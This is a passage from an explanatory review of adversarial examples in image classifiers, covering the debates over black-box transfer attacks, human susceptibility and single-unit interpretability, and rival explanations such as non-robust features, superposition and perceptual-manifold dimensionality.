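The outer 1 percent of a ball's radius holds 3 percent of its volume in three dimensions and 99.96 percent in 784. If the images with a given label filled such a region evenly, nearly all of them would be close to a decision boundary. Real digits don't fill a region evenly, and Tanay and Griffin's counterexample shows that high dimension alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples. But Choi's intuition is close to the one behind Daniely's 2025 proof for random networks.

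Ryan Tibshirani suspected that adversarial examples were connected to stability, which in learning theory usually means that replacing one training example barely changes the average error. Shalizi replied that the average error can be stable while the classifier itself changes a lot. Martin Azizyan added that a classifier could always be wrong on a dense set of images without any effect on its average error, which restates the comparison with the rational numbers. Shalizi agreed, but wished good luck to anyone trying to prove that there is "a countable dense subset of adversarial dogs".

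He then asked what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier, and wrote that someone should try a support vector machine. The suggestion came from a well-informed group of statisticians, but Biggio and colleagues had already published this experiment in the security field more than a year earlier, using digits as well as PDF files.

### Lipton's reply to the press

The coverage grew in December 2014, when Anh Nguyen and co-authors published patterns that people would not recognize but that networks labelled with over 99 percent confidence. Journalists and bloggers cited the two papers together as evidence that deep networks were easily fooled. Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, objected in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, a title that plays on Bi's. He called Szegedy and colleagues' claims modest and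 insightful, and thought their results were shocking only to people who expected these networks to think like humans.

Lipton argued that nearly all machine-learning methods are vulnerable to adversarial examples. In a logistic regression model with thousands of features, an attacker can change the prediction by pushing one numerical feature to an extreme value, and a person who can look at only a few features at a time might not notice. In a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of questions, one changed answer near the end can put an input in the wrong group.

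Lipton was right about the conclusion, but his logistic regression example works differently from an attack on an image. He conceded that pixel values have limits, so an attacker cannot rely on one extreme value. Karpathy's linear classifier of photographs, which failed after tiny changes to many pixels, supports Lipton's claim much better.

Goodfellow agreed that the flaw was not unique to deep learning. He also wrote that deep networks with adversarial training were the most resistant models his team had studied, though he based this on one-step attacks.

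### Does the attacker need the model?

Lipton also objected that an attacker needs access to the model to optimize an image for misclassification, and that such access "may not always be realistic". A spammer can send e-mails and see which ones Google's filter blocks, but is unlikely to get the filter itself. Likewise, he argued, nobody could alter a picture precisely enough to fool face-detection software without having the network.

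Spam was a poor choice of example, because Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that a spammer can learn to disguise spam well from a linear filter just by sending test messages, provided the spammer can send tens of thousands of them.

Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio discussed Lipton's essay in its comments. Gregory Piatetsky, the site's editor, thought the discussion was buried there and asked Goodfellow to expand his remarks into an article. The article listed eight misconceptions about adversarial examples. One was that an attacker must have access to the model. Goodfellow replied that adversarial examples generalize across models trained for the same task, even if the architectures and training sets differ. An attacker can therefore train their own model, make adversarial examples for it and use them against a model they have never seen.

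He gave no numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing* (2014), his paper on the linear explanation, had made the narrower claim that a wide variety of models misclassify the same example "in many cases". The rates he and his co-authors had published by then ranged from about 5 percent to well over half, depending on the models and the size of the changes. All came from models trained on the same collection of digits, and an outsider attacking a commercial service could not count on having such similar training data.

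Even a low success rate is useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each altered image has an 8 percent chance of fooling the hidden model, and the chances are independent, at least one of 20 images will succeed 81 percent of the time. The chances probably aren't independent, since a model that resists one image may resist similar ones. An 8 percent chance is also of little use to someone with a single attempt to get past a face detector. On the evidence of 2015, Goodfellow was right that an attacker could sometimes succeed without access to the model, but Lipton had a point that lacking access made the attack much harder, especially for photographs.

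Nicolas Papernot and colleagues produced better evidence the next year by attacking classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Google and Amazon. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) describes the method. The team uploaded training data to each service, which trained a classifier without revealing what kind of model it was. The team trained a substitute network and used it to make adversarial examples. MetaMind's network misclassified 82.84 percent of them, although people could still read the digits. The attack also worked on logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

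This supports Goodfellow much more strongly than anything he could have cited in 2015, although the MetaMind test used MNIST and the attackers had supplied the target's training data themselves. Later in 2016, *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reported fooling Clarifai, a commercial service that recognizes photographs, without access to its model or training data.

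### Would an attacker bother?

All of these attacks fed a digital file directly to the classifier. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone and gave those pictures to an ImageNet network. The network still misclassified a large fraction of them. The experiment made it plausible that an attack could work on a classifier that gets its images from a camera, although the smallest perturbations of 2013 might not have survived, because printing and photographing change an image in ways the attacker does not control.

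Doubts about realism then shifted to attackers' motives. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and co-authors, including Goodfellow, accepted that attackers could make such images but found no convincing real situation in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can notice. A spammer has no original message to stay close to and only needs a text that sells the product. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over.

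This is a serious objection to measuring security by the size of the smallest perturbation, and it is consistent with Biggio and Roli's complaint about minimal changes. But it does not make the systems safer, because an attacker who can change an image freely has more options than one who has to hide the change. A model that fails against tiny changes will therefore fail against the less restricted attacker too. The objection also does not address what had surprised people in 2014, that an accurate network could get such an easy image wrong.

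### Are people fooled too?

Both mikejuk and Bi had asked whether the human brain has the same flaw, and several Slashdot readers thought optical illusions had already shown that it does. Goodfellow argued that it does not. If our brains made the same kind of mistakes as the networks, he reasoned, adversarial examples would carry over to us as they do between models, and we would experience them as optical illusions, but we see nothing odd in them.

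The weak step in this argument is the assumption that shared mistakes would be obvious. Networks trained on separate halves of MNIST shared some mistakes, even though each misclassified fewer than 10 percent of the minimal adversarial examples made for the other. In people, an effect of that size would be a slight bias in their answers rather than a visible illusion, and an experimenter could detect it only by collecting many answers. Shalizi had suggested such an experiment to his reading group.

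*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, describes an experiment on people. The researchers made perturbations that fooled many networks at once, and added a step that imitated the blurring in the human eye to make the images more likely to fool people too. Volunteers saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second and had to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They made more mistakes on the adversarial pictures than on unaltered ones. They made fewer mistakes when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, so the errors were not only due to lower image quality. When a picture showed neither of the two objects, volunteers tended to choose the label that the perturbation was meant to produce.

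These changes were large enough to notice on a screen, and the volunteers had very little time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes and set no time limit. They altered one photograph in two ways, for example towards "cat" and towards "truck", showed both versions side by side, and asked which looked more like a cat. The original might show a vase, so neither answer was correct. People still chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 grey levels out of 255.

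Goodfellow and Shlens both co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the correction came partly from the same people. The statement that people are unaffected is wrong, but networks are still affected far more. A viewer with time to look still calls the vase a vase, while a network confidently changes its label. Goodfellow's contrast between people and machines therefore still holds for most practical purposes. But his argument about illusions implied that people would not be affected at all, and human vision can evidently pick up something in the perturbations, if only faintly.

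### The 2024 award

Ten years after the conference in Banff, ICLR (2024) gave its first Test of Time award, which the programme chairs chose from papers at the 2013 and 2014 meetings. The winner was *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, which introduced a widely used type of generative model. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was the runner-up. Its citation begins with the growing use of deep networks in real applications and the need to understand when they might "behave in undesirable ways", and credits the paper with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences against them. The citation does not mention the finding about single units and random combinations, which Lipton, in his KDnuggets essay, had called the main result.

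## What the perturbations say about learned features

The finding about single units is less famous than adversarial examples, but both concern what a network has learned when it labels images correctly. A feature is any quantity that a network computes from an image and can use to classify it, such as how furry the picture looks. Szegedy and colleagues doubted that each hidden unit computes a feature a person could name. Adversarial examples raised the harder question of whether the features that make a network accurate resemble the ones people use.

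### Single units and random directions

Before 2013, researchers often studied a hidden unit by collecting the images that excited it most. Let φ(x) be the list of outputs of one layer for the image x, and let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training. The method looks for

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over all x in I

The vector eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the expression in angle brackets is just the output of unit i. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v:

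x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩ over all x in I

One method selects the images with the largest value of a randomly weighted sum of all the units' outputs. If each unit had its own meaning, one might expect a random mixture of units to select unrelated images.

The images in each set shared visible features. For a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues showed the test digits that most strongly activated four units and four random directions. The digits for one unit were mostly 2s, as were those for one random direction. They described the unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" and the random direction as sensitive to a lower left loop. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that the layer as a whole carries the meaning, and that its individual units are no better a guide to it than random directions.

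This evidence is entirely visual, and descriptions that use "or" fit a row of digits rather easily. The team did not print random sets of images for comparison, the control that Shalizi later asked for. His *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* also record Ryan Tibshirani's suggestion that single units might still be more "prototypical" than random directions. The printed rows could not rule this out.

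Looking only at the top images also hides weaker responses. Suppose one unit responds only to dogs, with outputs up to 10, and another only to cars, with outputs up to 8. An equal mixture of the two, scaled to length 1, reaches 7.1 for the best dog and 5.7 for the best car. If at least ten dog pictures score above 5.7, the top ten will all be dogs, and the mixture will look like a dog detector because the cars appear only further down the list.

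### Counting the concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that detected particular concepts, instead of relying on visual inspection. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. A program marked the places where each unit's output was in the top 0.5 percent and compared them with the pixels marked for each concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04.

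If a unit and a concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of only 8 pixels is enough for a match. Human raters accepted 71 percent of the program's labels for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, compared with 91 percent of the descriptions written by people.

The team then rotated this layer, replacing its 256 outputs with 256 random, mutually perpendicular combinations of them. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80 percent, whereas it should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less.

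Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, found losses in two more networks, with ten random rotations of each. They also explained that the 2013 pictures had been misleading because the top images for some mixtures, such as one that seemed to detect heads, looked highly consistent even though the mixture matched the concept less well over the whole collection.

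These results contradict the strong 2013 claim that individual units do not differ from random combinations of units. They are more consistent with the claim that the layer as a whole holds the information, because rotation destroys none of it and later layers can undo the rotation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on rotated outputs, accuracy reached 51.7 percent, compared with 51.9 percent without rotation.

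A network that undoes the rotation gives every image the same scores as before, so it has the same adversarial examples. How easily single units can be interpreted therefore does not determine whether small changes to an image fool the network.

### Doubts about what the networks had learned

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues compared accurate classifiers to a Potemkin village, a row of house fronts with nothing behind them. They suspected that the classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the correct labels, and only seemed to have done so because test images come from the same source as training images.

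"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" questioned the common practice in computer vision of treating two images as similar if a network's internal outputs for them were close. It argued that this measure of similarity must be flawed if an invisible change can move an image to another class.

Sabour and co-authors tested this in 2015 by attacking the internal outputs directly. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the optimization problem. For a source image x_s, a guide image x_g and a chosen layer k, the attacker solves

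minimize ‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x_g)‖₂² subject to ‖x − x_s‖∞ < δ

Each pixel must change by less than δ, so that the result looks like the source, but its outputs at an internal layer should match those of the guide. The "ostrich" attack only had to change the final label, while here the attacker tries to match every output of the layer, of which there can be thousands.

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Sabour and co-authors used a separate technique to turn the altered layer outputs back into pictures, and these resembled the guide image. The layers above were therefore receiving input close to what the guide image itself would produce, so the fault can't lie only in the final step that turns features into labels.

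AlexNet's last hidden layer has far fewer outputs than a photograph has pixel values, so some images must share the same internal outputs. It is more surprising that an image whose internal outputs nearly match the guide's can look so similar to an unrelated picture. Hand-designed features can be manipulated in a similar way. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work by Tatu and co-authors showing that small adversarial changes can give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images.

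### Useful features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the networks had learned real patterns in the images that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network uses these patterns along with the ones people recognize.

Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f assigns a number to each image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

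E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change δ that the attacker may make:

E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but falls below zero under attack.

The earlier example from Tsipras and co-authors, in which an attacker could change every input by 0.6, contains both robust and non-robust features. The single strong input, which matched the label 95 percent of the time, has a usefulness of 0.9. The attack lowers this to 0.3, so the feature is robust. The average of the 100 weak inputs, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.95, but the attack lowers this to −0.95, so it is non-robust.

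Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. Suppose one input averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier weights each input by its average divided by its variance, which is 1 for the first and 40 for the second. It is right 98.7 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for a classifier that uses only the first input. But the average example is only 0.12 from the best classifier's boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the first input.

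This boundary is tilted in Tanay and Griffin's sense, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new data, so overfitting does not explain it. In the Gaussian model, training against an attacker leaves the learned averages correct but makes the learned variances too large. If the learned variance of the second input is 0.1 instead of the true 0.0025, the weight on that input drops from 40 to 1.

### Removing the fragile features from the data

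If the fragile features are in the data, removing them should let ordinary training produce a network that resists attack. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10 with a version of the matching technique. They used an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image x, they picked another image at random and altered it until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same outputs as it did for x. They then gave the altered image the label of x.

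An ordinary network trained on these images was accurate on the normal test set and resisted attacks fairly well, though less well than the network used to build them. When the team built the images with an ordinary network instead, a network trained on them was still accurate but had almost no resistance to attacks. Those images mostly still looked like the random starting image, much as Sabour's altered images looked like their source.

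The comparison supports the claim that the choice of features in the data affects robustness. It doesn't show that ordinary training alone can produce robustness, because the data was built using a network already trained to be robust. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture, so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

### Learning from wrong labels

The best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information about real images:

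1. Train an ordinary network on the normal training set.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
5. Test the new network on normal, unaltered images with their correct labels.

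The team chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, the target was random, so the visible object gave almost no information about the label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects in this second version would call every dog in the test set a cat and score close to zero.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
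|---|---|---|
| Normal images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. The new network trained only on perturbed images whose labels looked wrong to a person, but it classified ordinary photographs far better than chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. The patterns it learned from the perturbations must therefore also occur in unaltered images and go with the correct class there.

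One possible weakness is that the perturbations might contain a little of what people see in the target class. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage in a published reply and found that it could account for a little of the accuracy in the version with random targets. Leakage is less likely to explain the accuracy with fixed targets, where the network scored 43.7 percent even though the visible object consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

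The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on different samples of the same kind of image should learn many of the same fragile patterns, so a change that reverses one of these patterns should fool them all. To test this, the team made the fixed-target data with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that learned most from this data were also, when given ordinary training instead, fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The sample is small, but the prediction could easily have failed.

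### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled the network they were made for but not other networks. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these perturbations, the new network did not learn to classify normal images. Some adversarial examples are therefore errors that do not correspond to any useful pattern in the data.

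Ilyas and colleagues took this as support for their explanation of carry-over, since perturbations without shared features behaved as it predicts. They also accepted that adversarial examples can have other causes, which makes their title too strong. Their results show that useful but fragile features are enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that they cause all of them. The random networks in the theorems discussed earlier, for example, have adversarial examples despite learning nothing from data.

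Goh also found a gap in the definition. If a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.9 is added to a quantity that is unrelated to the label but easy for an attacker to change, the rescaled sum has a usefulness of about 0.64, and the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label. The sum therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though the part that the attacker changes doesn't predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this, but pointed out that such features could not explain the relabelling results, because the perturbations would change only the unrelated part and a network that learned from them would fail on normal images.

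*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially sceptical groups in this exchange, published in the online journal *Distill*, replicated and largely extended the findings. The paper then asks whether the features are real aspects of the world, and suggests that people may miss them because their eyesight is limited or because they cannot grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. In the 2023 experiment, people slightly favoured the picture altered towards "cat", which suggests that they do not miss the features entirely.

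### Features that share directions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units can have at most 20 feature directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This works well when most features are absent from most images, because then few features interfere with each other at once.

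If feature i has direction fᵢ and strength aᵢ, it adds aᵢ⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩ to the apparent strength of feature j. A network can learn to ignore small amounts of this interference by subtracting a constant. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that all overlap with the same target feature, and their small contributions add up, as the pixel changes do in the linear explanation.

Suppose 100 directions of length 1 are spread evenly through 20 dimensions. Before any constant or cut-off takes effect, a perturbation of length 1 can change the reading of one feature by up to √(100/20), or about 2.2, compared with 1 if the directions did not overlap.

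Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 numbers into 20 units and tried to reconstruct them. They trained 30 of these networks and varied how often each number was zero. Rarer features led to more overlap, and networks with more overlap were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped once, when the networks stored features as pairs pointing in opposite directions, and Gorton and Lewis could not fully explain why.

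They then added adversarial training, which reduced both the overlap and the vulnerability. Many of the networks became more resistant than their remaining overlap would predict, so the amount of overlap is not the only thing that affects vulnerability, even in a system this simple.

For image classifiers, the evidence is less direct, because nobody can list all the features of a real network and measure how they overlap. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few features chosen from a large learned set. Rebuilding worked better for adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than for an ordinary one, and they interpret this as a sign of less overlap. They could think of no other explanation, but under the features account, the adversarially trained networks may have stopped using fragile features and so have fewer features to rebuild.

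They also found that ordinary photographs activated an average of 126 features in the last stage of the network. An attack with many gradient steps raised this to 351, but the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step, raised it to 128. One-step attacks usually fool ordinary networks too, so an error does not seem to require many extra active features in the last stage.

### Everything the network accepts as a cat

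Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network confidently assigns to that class, including images no camera would produce. In most of their tests, "confidently" means with a probability above 0.9.

To sample the set for "cat", they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was 90 percent sure that it saw a cat. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, using the participation ratio:

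(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

The λs are the variances along D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 2 if two of them are equal and the rest are zero, and D if all are equal.

For each class in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 95 percent test accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs. For ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20. CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, gave equally large values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters.

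Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which spreads in almost every direction must pass close to any image, so a small change can move the image into the set. They predict that networks with smaller participation ratios should resist attacks better, and that random images should lie further from the sets these networks accept. Both predictions held across 18 networks. The most resistant networks still had ratios of about 250. A few of their samples, for classes with the lowest ratios, looked recognizably like a dog, a horse or a deer, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

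The two measurements are not independent, however, because a short distance automatically produces a high ratio. If a network classifies uniform noise as a cat after a tiny change, the resulting samples are almost the same as the original noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072. The comparison with people also relies on collections of photographs, not on tests of which images people would accept as cats.

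The team's geometric model is also too crude to explain very small perturbations. They estimate that the squared distance from a random point to a randomly placed ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attacker who may change each CIFAR-10 value by up to 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.7.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

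| Account | Source of the weakness | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features (Ilyas and colleagues) | Patterns in the data that predict the label but are easy to reverse | Removing them from the data makes ordinary training yield more resistant networks; networks that learn similar patterns share errors |
| Superposition (Gorton and Lewis) | Too many features for the available directions | Less overlap makes a network harder to attack; resistance costs capacity |
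| Dimensional misalignment (Salvatore and colleagues) | The network accepts far too many images as each class | No network becomes fully resistant until its accepted images vary in about as few directions as photographs do |

All three accounts treat adversarial training as a change in what the network represents, and they link resistance to adversarial examples with how understandable the network is. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations of a network cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people while it relies on fragile features. Gorton and Lewis expect units to be easier to interpret when features overlap less. Salvatore and colleagues found recognizable samples only in resistant networks.

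The accounts differ on whether a perturbation is meaningful. In the features account, it often contains real evidence for the wrong class. Gorton and Lewis accept the relabelling result but interpret the perturbation as a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target, which would explain why it looks like noise. Salvatore and colleagues don't dispute the result but argue that fragile features alone cannot explain why resistant networks accept a narrower range of images in every respect. This objection seems weak, because a network that ignores fragile patterns should need larger changes before it classifies noise as a cat, and its samples would then vary in fewer directions.

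The linear classifiers of 2013 are evidence against superposition as the main cause of adversarial examples. They had no hidden units in which features could overlap, yet the one with weak weight decay was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers. The other two accounts fit these classifiers better, because a linear classifier can put large weights on fragile pixel patterns, and it labels any input far enough on the right side of its boundaries as a given digit, whether or not the input looks like one.

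Superposition could still make deep networks easier to fool. Measuring how much would require reducing the overlap between features in a real image classifier while keeping its training data and the features themselves the same. The features account predicts that the classifier would stay easy to fool, while the superposition account predicts that it would become much harder to fool. Gorton and Lewis write that they have no method for controlling superposition in real models, so they could not run this test.
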